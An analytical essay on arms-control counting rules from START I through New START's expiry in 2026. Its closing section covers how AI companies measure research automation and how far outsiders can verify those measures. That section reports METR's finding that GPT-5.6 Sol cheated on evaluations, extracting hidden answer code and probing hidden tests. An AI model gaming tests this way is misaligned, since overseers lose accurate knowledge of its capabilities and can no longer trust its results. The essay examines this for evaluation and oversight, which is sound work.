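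Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, calls the Reykjavik rule the biggest Soviet concession to the Americans. He took no part in making the rule but had to work with it after becoming the chief Soviet negotiator in 1989.

### From one per bomber to ten

The Reykjavik summit did not settle how to count cruise missiles. Akhromeyev had explained that adding one long-range cruise missile to a bomber with bombs would raise its count from one warhead to two. By that method, a B-52 with bombs and 20 cruise missiles would have counted as 21 warheads.

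According to Nazarkin, the Americans insisted on treating cruise missiles like bombs, so that everything on an aircraft counted as one unit. This went further than Nitze's offer at Reykjavik of a sublimit of 1,500 cruise missiles within the overall limit of 6,000. The Soviets rejected the single-unit rule.

The two sides also disagreed on the range at which a cruise missile counted as long-range. A bomber whose cruise missiles had a shorter range would count as one warhead instead of eight or ten. The Soviet Union wanted to keep SALT II's threshold of 600 kilometres. The United States asked for 1,500, came down to 1,000, and in Moscow in May 1990 Secretary of State Baker made a final offer of 800.

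Both sides had military reasons for their positions. Soviet interceptor aircraft could reach about 600 kilometres, so a bomber with longer-range missiles could launch them from beyond the interceptors' reach. The Americans were flight-testing Tacit Rainbow, a missile with a range of 800 kilometres. A few hours before Baker was due to leave, he promised that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead and accepted 600 kilometres. The United States later cancelled the missile.

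Nazarkin also faced opposition at home. On 30 March 1990 a Politburo commission met mainly to discuss the counting rules for bombers, but Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for defence, argued against any treaty at all. The commission agreed on compromise instructions, and Gorbachev later overruled Baklanov.

Bush and Gorbachev announced most of the final rule at the Washington summit, in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990). Only the Soviet terms changed after that.

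| | United States, 1990 and 1991 | Soviet Union, June 1990 | Soviet Union, July 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers at the reduced count | 150 | 210 | 180 |
| Warheads counted for each | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Most cruise missiles allowed on each | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Most missiles left out of the count | 1,500 | 840 | 1,440 |

(Nazarkin gives 150 bombers for each side, but the treaty text has 180 for the Soviet Union.)

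The change almost eliminated the gap between the two sides' numbers of uncounted missiles. It reduced by 30 the number of bombers the Soviet Union could have counted at the lower rate, but the Soviet Union had only 99 cruise-missile bombers and was not close to that limit.

Each Soviet bomber still counted as eight weapons after its permitted load rose from 12 to 16, so eight cannot have been a fixed share of the load. The count of ten for each American bomber is half of 20 and close to the midpoint between the American proposal of one and a full count of 20. The negotiators may have chosen it as a compromise between the two, but neither the joint statement nor Nazarkin's account explains how they arrived at the counts.

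A lower number for Soviet bombers had a practical reason. Nazarkin explains that American bombers could refuel at bases near Soviet territory, while Soviet bombers had to fly to their targets and back without such bases. He estimates that each additional cruise missile reduced a bomber's range by 700 kilometres. The American commentary also says that Soviet bombers carried fewer missiles.

Counting the full load of bombers above the thresholds was a concession to Moscow. Soviet officials worried that a flat count of ten per bomber would leave too many American missiles uncounted, and the thresholds limited that number.

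### Testing the reasons for the discount

Supporters of the discount argued that bombers are less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. A bomber takes hours to arrive and can be recalled, while a ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour and cannot. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) quotes Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, as saying that the United States had favoured bombers on these grounds for some 40 years.

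This is a good reason to prefer a force with more weapons on bombers and fewer on missiles, and a discount encourages that. But it does not explain the details of START I. A B-52 with bombs is no faster than a B-52 with cruise missiles, yet the treaty counted the first as one warhead and the second as ten. Speed also does not explain why the counting rule changed after the 150th American cruise-missile bomber. Akhromeyev did not accept that the argument applied to cruise-missile bombers, and told Nitze they were as destabilising as other strategic weapons.

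Air defences explain the difference between bombs and cruise missiles much better. A crew dropping bombs must fly over or near the target, and defenders may shoot the aircraft down with all its weapons still aboard. A crew with long-range cruise missiles can release them from outside the defended area. The Soviets insisted on a 600-kilometre line, which matched the reach of their interceptors. This is strong evidence that air defences mattered to the negotiators.

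However, this reason does not justify a count of one. The CIA had once assumed that a late-model B-52 carried ten weapons. Counting those ten as one would be accurate only if nine failed to reach their targets, and the American government was unlikely to be buying new bombers if it expected that. The rule also applied to Soviet bombers, which would have faced different defences.

Verification is the weakest explanation for the size of the discount. Neither side could see a bomber's load, so each type of aircraft had to be counted as carrying a fixed number of weapons. But as with the Poseidon missile, a high number was as easy to check as a low one, whether each of 150 B-52s counted as 20 weapons or ten.

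Counting bombers at full load was workable, because both sides had agreed to do it above the treaty's thresholds. The rule for bombers above the thresholds used a separate number for each variant, which avoided over-counting the B-52Gs. A flat 20 would have been too high for them because they had room for only 12.

Verification also played little part in the Reykjavik discussion of the bomber rule. In the Soviet minutes, Akhromeyev justifies the one-warhead count by citing range, and Nitze defends bombers by citing air defences. The two sides argued at length about verifying cruise missiles on ships, which could use the same launchers for nuclear and conventional missiles. Richard Perle, an American defence official, said that for bombers, by contrast, a solution had been "possible and easily realized" because the aircraft had been configured for their weapons from the start.

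The remaining explanation, the American advantage in bombers, fits the bargaining well. The United States had 574 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 162. It asked for the discount throughout the talks and wanted the treaty to count even fewer bomber weapons than it eventually did. Nazarkin says both governments tried to use the differences between their forces in their own favour.

Self-interest explains why the United States asked for the rule, but not why Moscow agreed. Akhromeyev told Nitze that the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer than 350 bombers, so he knew the rule would favour the United States. In exchange for his offer, he wanted deep cuts in strategic weapons and a firm commitment to limit cruise missiles on ships. "You can see to what difficult ends we are going," he said after making it. "You must do this as well." Most likely, both sides could justify some discount because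 bombers were slow and faced air defences, and bargaining determined its size.

### Effects on American bomber planning

The rule undercounted some bombers more than others. A B-2 carrying 16 bombs counted as one warhead toward the ceiling, a sixteenth of its load, while a B-52 carrying 20 cruise missiles counted as ten, half its load.

The counting rule also gave the United States a strong reason to keep long-range nuclear cruise missiles off the B-1. B-52s already filled the 150 places at the reduced count, so every B-1 equipped for these missiles would have added its full load to the total. At the treaty's maximum of 20 per bomber, the 95 B-1s would have counted as 1,900 warheads instead of 95. The Soviet Union wanted assurance that the B-1s did not carry the missiles, and the two delegations set out detailed provisions to provide it in a legally binding letter.

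Under Article III, a bomber newly equipped for cruise missiles counted at the higher number as soon as it left the workshop, but a bomber converted to a category with a lower count kept its old number until the other side had inspected it or had let 20 days pass without doing so. Within a type, nuclear cruise-missile bombers, other nuclear bombers and conventional bombers had to be distinguishable from one another.

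This last requirement caused trouble for the B-52, because the Air Force also used it to launch a conventional cruise missile that looked the same as the nuclear one. Under START I, any type of long-range cruise missile first tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear, whatever warhead it carried. A later conventional type could be left out of the count only if it looked different from nuclear ones.

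In June 1992 the American and Russian presidents agreed on an easier way to move some bombers to conventional roles. Their understanding, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992), let each side remove up to 100 heavy bombers from the count if they had never been equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. These bombers had to have their own bases with no nuclear weapons, and their crews could not train for nuclear missions. B-52s that had been equipped for nuclear cruise missiles did not qualify, but the B-1 did, and by 2000 the Air Force had moved all its B-1s to conventional roles.

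The difficulty became pressing when officials considered a further treaty with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. One plan, described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, was to keep 61 B-52s for nuclear missions, counted at eight warheads each, and use another 14 only for conventional missions. To convince Russia that the 14 could not carry nuclear cruise missiles, the Air Force would have had to remove the missiles' mountings. But the conventional missile used the same mountings, and no other American aircraft was configured to carry it, so the conversion would have removed the conventional capability the Air Force wanted to preserve.

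Another plan was to keep 75 B-52s and declare six weapons for each, which would have counted as only 450 weapons toward the ceiling. But it would have limited each aircraft to six conventional cruise missiles, although a B-52 had room for 20. American attempts to agree with Russia on a way to tell conventional and nuclear cruise missiles apart had failed. In May 2000 General Michael Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, told a Senate committee that if the ceilings came down further, his service would need "either counting-rule relief or reattribution".

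## How later US–Russian treaties changed the count, 1993–2026

The plans that worried General Ryan in 2000 were based on a stricter bomber rule than START I's. In START II, which Presidents George Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, the two countries agreed to cut their forces to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads each and to count each nuclear bomber as the number of weapons it was equipped to carry. Twenty B-2s with room for 16 bombs each would have counted as 320 warheads, instead of 20 under START I.

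START II counted the weapons each bomber was equipped to carry, so inspectors could check the count by looking at the aircraft, without knowing how many bombs were stored nearby. The treaty provided for exhibitions at which they could see the equipment. Nobody tested the arrangement, because the treaty never entered into force. The Russian parliament approved it in 2000 on conditions tied to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and Russia abandoned START II in June 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty.

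### A ceiling without a counting rule

In May 2002, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but did not define a deployed strategic warhead.

Each government therefore used its own definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The United States counted the warheads on its missiles and the bomber weapons stored at its bomber bases. Russia counted no bomber weapons because it kept none on its aircraft.

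In March 2010, Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and Russia about 2,600, including bomber weapons. Counting each bomber as one warhead would reduce the American total to about 1,650 and the Russian total to about 1,740. Leaving out bombers, as Russia did, would make both totals slightly lower.

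Russia had about 400 warheads more than the Moscow Treaty's ceiling, and 500 more than the United States, when both sides were counted by a method close to the American one. If each side used its own method, Russia was comfortably below the ceiling and had at least 360 fewer warheads than the United States. Neither count put Russia in violation, because the deadline was more than two years away, but the treaty gave no way to decide which total was right.

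The American definition also let the United States lower its total by moving weapons. Kristensen reported that the country had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage over the previous five years. This reduction was meaningful because the stored weapons would have taken longer to use, but it did not eliminate them.

The missing rule did less harm than it might have, because START I remained in force until December 2009 and both sides kept exchanging data under it. They were due to report their Moscow Treaty totals only once, on 31 December 2012, and a new treaty replaced that one almost two years earlier.

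### New START counts the warheads on each missile

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the new treaty, called New START, in April 2010. It took effect in February 2011 and set three limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and nuclear bombers
- 800 missile launchers and nuclear bombers, whether deployed or not

For missiles, New START counted the reentry vehicles actually in place, so two missiles of the same type could have different counts, and either count could change while the treaty was in force. This suited the United States, whose navy loaded different numbers of warheads on its Trident II missiles. Pifer (2010) points out in *New START* that START I had counted every Trident II as carrying eight warheads, although most, if not all, carried fewer.

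Each government declared its total and updated it every six months. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base to check the declared loads. Their hosts had to list the number of warheads on every missile there before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. The inspectors then counted the warheads on that missile. Under START I, inspectors had only confirmed that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type.

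If the United States had secretly put two extra warheads on 78 of its 400 Minuteman IIIs, it would have exceeded the ceiling of 1,550 by about 10 percent. Russian inspectors who used all ten visits to check Minutemen at random would have had an 89 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year. In practice they would also have wanted to inspect submarine missiles, which would have lowered the odds.

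New START also stopped counting missiles that were no longer there. START I had treated almost every silo and submarine tube as loaded until its owner eliminated it. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives examples. The United States had retired its MX missiles by 2005, but START I still counted their 50 empty silos as deployed launchers. At the treaty's original ten warheads per missile, they would have added 500 warheads to the American total. START I also kept counting 96 tubes on four submarines that the navy had converted so that they could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

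Under New START, a launcher counted as deployed only if it contained a missile. Every missile had its own identifying number, and each side had to notify the other whenever it put a missile into a launcher or took one out.

Because inspectors could count reentry vehicles directly, the negotiators dropped several older, indirect rules. New START did not limit throw-weight or define a new type of missile, so the argument over the SS-25 could not have arisen under it. The two sides no longer needed test data for counting, and they agreed to leave telemetry unencrypted on no more than five flight tests a year. Russia had resisted sharing even that much. According to Pifer, Russia was testing two new missiles while the United States planned to keep its old ones, so it expected to reveal more than it learned.

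New START's count measured the warheads on missiles more accurately than START I's, but it did not measure how many more the missiles could carry. The United States planned to reach 1,550 mainly by taking warheads off its missiles and storing many of them. Pifer thought it could put enough back within months to deploy perhaps more than 3,000. START I's fixed numbers had given some idea of this spare capacity because they overstated the actual load. New START constrained it only through limits on launchers and bombers. Russia had much less room to add warheads because, in Kristensen's judgment, its deployed missiles were already close to full.

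### The same force under both treaties

A small invented force shows how the rules differed. It has 110 Minuteman III silos (ten empty), 50 Trident II missiles and 20 B-52s equipped for cruise missiles. The START I column uses the warhead numbers originally attributed to each type.

| | START I count | New START count | Weapons if the bombers are fully loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each | 300 | 100 | 100 |
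| 10 empty Minuteman III silos | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 Trident IIs with four warheads each | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 B-52s with room for 20 cruise missiles each | 200 | 20 | 400 |
| Total | 930 | 320 | 700 |

START I over-counts the missiles by 430 warheads and under-counts the bombers by 200. New START counts the missiles correctly but under-counts the bombers by 380. New START's total is further from 700 because START I's two errors partly cancel out.

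For the real forces, the New START rules gave counts closer to the number of warheads actually deployed. The next table combines the last START I data exchange, which Pifer reports, with his and Kristensen's figures for deployed warheads. The dates differ by about eight months, but the gaps between the figures are too large for that to matter much.

| | START I count, July 2009 | Warheads deployed, including bomber weapons | New START count, March 2010 |
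|---|---|---|---|
| United States | over 5,900 | 2,100–2,200 | about 1,650 |
| Russia | almost 3,900 | 2,600–2,700 | about 1,740 |

The START I rules overstated the American force by a factor of about 2.7 and the Russian force by about half. The American overstatement arose mostly because the United States had removed many warheads and retired many missiles without eliminating the launchers. The New START rules understated the American force by about a fifth and the Russian force by about a third.

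The choice of rules also changed which side was ahead. The United States led by about 2,000 warheads under START I's rules, and the two sides were almost level under New START's. Russia led by roughly 500 in weapons actually deployed.

### One warhead for each bomber

The New START shortfall came entirely from bombers, because the treaty counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry. Kristensen called this a "fake" counting rule. A base with 22 B-52s would count as 22 warheads even if it had hundreds of weapons in storage. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base would count as 36 warheads, although they could carry up to 16 weapons each.

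Kristensen's main objection was that counting each bomber as one warhead left room under the ceiling for more missile warheads, which New START did not limit separately. A side with 60 bombers, for example, could have 1,490 warheads on its missiles and still meet the 1,550 limit. If each bomber could carry 16 weapons, the force would have 2,450 in all, more than the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200 would have allowed under the American definition. Kristensen estimated that the rule left about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones uncounted.

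Defenders of the rule had a good reason not to count actual loads, since neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. Under the missile rule, inspectors would have found nothing on a B-52, and the entire bomber force would have counted as zero. The negotiators therefore had to choose some number, and both Pifer and the Congressional Research Service describe the choice of one per bomber as more or less arbitrary.

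Pifer also pointed to START I's discount for bombers. That is a fair precedent for aircraft with bombs and short-range missiles, which START I already counted as one warhead each. It is a weak precedent for aircraft with cruise missiles, because START I counted most of those aircraft as eight or ten warheads each.

Verification could also explain why the two sides settled for a fixed number per bomber. American officials said that the United States had wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons and that Russia had refused because it did not want inspectors in the storage bunkers at its bases. But Kristensen asked why the two countries chose one rather than ten, which START I had used, or 12, which he gave as a middling load for their bombers. Either number would have been as easy to check as one. When a reporter asked Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official responsible for arms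 control, to explain the rule, she talked about the importance of the treaty instead.

START II's rule, which counted what each aircraft was equipped to carry, would also have avoided both bunker inspections and a flat number.

The more likely reason for counting each bomber as one warhead is that it suited both governments. The rule let Russia stay closer to the United States in total warheads without giving up its bomber weapons, and it let the United States keep more warheads on its missiles. Russia may also have accepted the rule because counting American bomber weapons in full would have required the United States to cut about 450 more warheads. The United States would probably have taken many of those off submarine missiles, and could have put them back in a crisis.

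Between 1991 and 2010, the missile count became more accurate because the two governments let inspectors see the warheads on missiles. They did not let inspectors see the bomber weapons stored in bunkers, and they agreed on a lower number for those weapons than before, which made the bomber count less accurate.

### The end of inspections

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The two governments still extended the treaty for five years in early 2021. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits.

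Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives 2023 as the year Russia stopped allowing inspections. The visits ended in 2020 and the refusal became official policy in 2023, so both dates make sense. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges in 2023.

The loss of access damaged New START's warhead count more than it would have damaged START I's. An analyst could still have worked out a START I total for most of the Russian force from satellite photographs, though mobile missiles would have been harder to count. New START's rule was more accurate, but it depended on what each missile carried and so relied more on Russian cooperation. Once the declarations and inspections had stopped, the United States could not check the New START total with satellite photographs alone.

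Both governments said they were still observing the limits. By early 2026, Fox News had reported expert estimates that each side had about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads, above the ceiling of 1,550. The bomber rule may explain the difference, because such estimates often include bomber weapons. Without inspections, outsiders could not rule out extra warheads on missiles.

### Expiry in February 2026

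New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two sides had already used. In 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year after it expired if the United States did the same, but President Trump never took up the offer.

The American government argued that New START was no longer worth preserving. Trump called it a "bad deal" and said Russia was "grossly" violating it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026, and that an extension would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible. He pointed to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, and to China's growing arsenal. China had more than 600 warheads by then and would have about 1,000 by 2030, according to one projection.

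The treaty did have these gaps, but ending the limits on Russia did not close them, and China had already refused to join. Dmitry Medvedev, who had signed New START and was now deputy chair of Russia's security council, said there would never be another treaty on the American terms. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, acknowledged the treaty's shortcomings but said, "We did lose something." She said the treaty had provided a foundation that was now gone.

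American and Russian negotiators discussed the expiry in Abu Dhabi that week. Axios reported that they had considered observing the limits informally for at least six months. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, replied that any extension would have to be formal, but said both sides saw a need to begin arms talks as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries agreed to reopen a high-level military channel that had been closed since 2021.

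The arms talks did not follow. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington still wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that the United States and Russia were not holding talks on the subject, and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

### What remained in late 2026

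On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The declaration commits the three countries to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but contains no ceilings, counting rules or inspections (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

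The day after the summit, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). On 26 November the Russian news agency Bashinform quoted Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov as saying that diplomats would continue the work but that the three countries had not yet planned separate consultations on nuclear risks (*Ушаков* (2026)).

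Some older arrangements between Washington and Moscow were still operating. The two governments told each other in advance about certain missile launches, and each kept a nuclear risk reduction centre staffed around the clock to pass urgent messages. These measures help prevent a government from mistaking a test for an attack, but do not limit how many weapons either side can have.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* discusses a more ambitious idea, in which the United States, Russia and China would voluntarily promise to keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. If he is right, a rival could check China's promise by counting launchers, without finding out which were loaded. The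 United States and Russia have had enough launchers that a rival would also need to know how many were loaded. The article warns that an agreement without formal verification could become unstable.

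## Measures of AI research automation and who can check them, 2025–2026

Two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Each company decided for itself what to count, and the two count different things.

Automation of AI research is hard to measure partly because the term can refer to two quantities. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, uses it for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, which makes speed the quantity to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI carrying out parts of the research process, from choosing ideas to designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. This definition points to measuring the share of the work that AI does.

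A large share does not guarantee a large gain in speed. If the stages of a project follow one another and AI speeds up only some of them, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time unaffected + share of time affected ÷ how many times faster that part becomes)

Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes the coding eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then goes about 1.5 times faster (1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 8)). Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times faster, because the other 60 percent would take as long as before.

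### The share of code that AI writes

The share of code that AI writes is the simplest figure to collect. Chan and colleagues cite a Google figure of 50 percent of new code, which the company has since updated to 75 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase.

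These percentages have different denominators. Google's covers a company that also makes a search engine, maps and phones, so much of the code has nothing to do with AI research. Anthropic's covers production code, and according to The Decoder, the figure rises above 90 percent when scripts and experiments are included. For example, if AI wrote 800 of 1,000 lines of production code and all of another 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, its share would be 80 percent without the scripts and 90 percent with them.

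Outsiders cannot check any of these figures because the code is private, though they can count some public code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5 percent of all public changes on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. But most of those changes presumably come from Anthropic's customers, and they show little about research inside the company.

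The larger problem is that code is an intermediate product. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's code output has risen about eightfold but that the real productivity gain is unclear. Anthropic has found that human code review is now the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. OpenAI's experiment counts are also hard to interpret. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without better AI.

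### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI divided the work of an AI laboratory into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI systems automate it.

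The last column below follows from the figures that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports for August 2026.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together | More than 64% |
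| 0 to 2 | Anything from nothing to speeding up parts of the task | Less than 10% |

Anthropic's headline figure was the 26 percent, up from below 1 percent in February. Using the same ratings, it could have announced instead that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of its research, or that AI does none of it autonomously.

If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have produced the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, so the rise does not mean that Claude did 26 times as much. Levels 3 and 4 are also hard to tell apart. A researcher who gives Claude a broad request and then corrects it five times might be supervising it (level 4) or closely directing it (level 3). Epoch AI described its own ratings as "quite subjective".

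Calculating a share of "work" also requires a weight for each task. If AI leads one task out of four, and that task used to take people a tenth of their time, AI's share is 25 percent when the tasks count equally and 10 percent when they are weighted by time.

Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged two of the weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the use of AI systems to evaluate work that AI systems did. Anthropic reports that, in a pilot that gave outside researchers access to usage data, the testing organisation METR found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take correlated with the known times from an earlier study of programmers. This is mildly reassuring, but estimates that were all double the true times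 would also correlate perfectly with them. The comparison also tested estimates of how long a task takes, which is easier to establish than who led it.

Outsiders without access cannot confirm anything about Anthropic's 26 percent figure. Anthropic says other companies could reproduce the index with their own data and have third parties validate it (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It also plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These evaluators could rate a sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then compare the two sets.

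Even a careful audit would be limited by the task list, which describes how people do research now. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results. If AI systems exchange results in some other way, nobody will need the memo, and the task will disappear without AI having automated it.

OpenAI also uses Epoch AI's list, but it sorts the text its coding agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) produce by type of task. It found that high-level planning was still a very small fraction of that text. This figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, because a short planning document may matter more than thousands of lines of code.

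### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements".

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and does not limit how often a person may step in. A system that completed one in five such tasks with frequent help might qualify, as might one that completed nearly all of them without help.

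OpenAI's data suggest that its agents still need substantial help. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and the tasks in the definition are longer, at a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates could be too high if agents did worse in those cases.

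OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It counted every eight hours of agent running time as a workday. An agent running day and night therefore produces three agent-workdays every 24 hours, so the ratio equals slightly more than one such agent for each researcher at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure describes how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that fails after 12 hours adds more to the total than one that succeeds in an hour.

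Outsiders can test OpenAI's released models on their own research tasks, but they cannot confirm the company's claim about its internal work. To its credit, OpenAI published the intervention rate, which weakens its own headline claim. It also warned that code counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and said companies should have to report their progress publicly.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

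The best-known outside test comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers to do software tasks and timed them. Speeding up a program for testing stock-trading strategies, for example, took a person about eight hours. METR has an AI model attempt the same tasks and estimates the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and about three hours for GPT-5.

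In June 2026 METR tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not settle on a score because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it designed its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

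METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10 and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10 and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the cheating attempts are left out, the rate is 3 out of 6 and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

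Scoring cheating as failure makes sense if the goal is to learn whether a model does the work it is given. A laboratory gains nothing from an experiment whose result the model copied from an answer file. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this method can understate its ability. The method would also suit a company that wanted to stay below a limit, because more cheating would lower the score.

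Scoring cheating as success has the opposite fault, because finding a hidden answer takes a different skill from doing the task. The estimate of over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is also far longer than any task METR tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day.

Leaving the attempts out would be neutral only if the model had cheated at random, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

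METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same test runs. Similarly, the SS-19 was the same missile whether or not Moscow agreed to classify it as heavy. The scores also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

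METR still had to judge how dangerous the model was. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the most independent measure available did not settle how dangerous the model was.

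METR's independence was also limited. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How much faster research is going

None of these measures shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. One way to find out is to ask researchers, as Anthropic did for a risk report in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its judgement of what its models could do mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Each answer therefore moves the result by more than six percentage points. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had agreed, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed.

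METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation, when AI could speed up research substantially before reaching that point.

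Anthropic has since used a measure based on results, asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that this had not happened.

METR then studied the question from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, and published its findings on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It measured progress partly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

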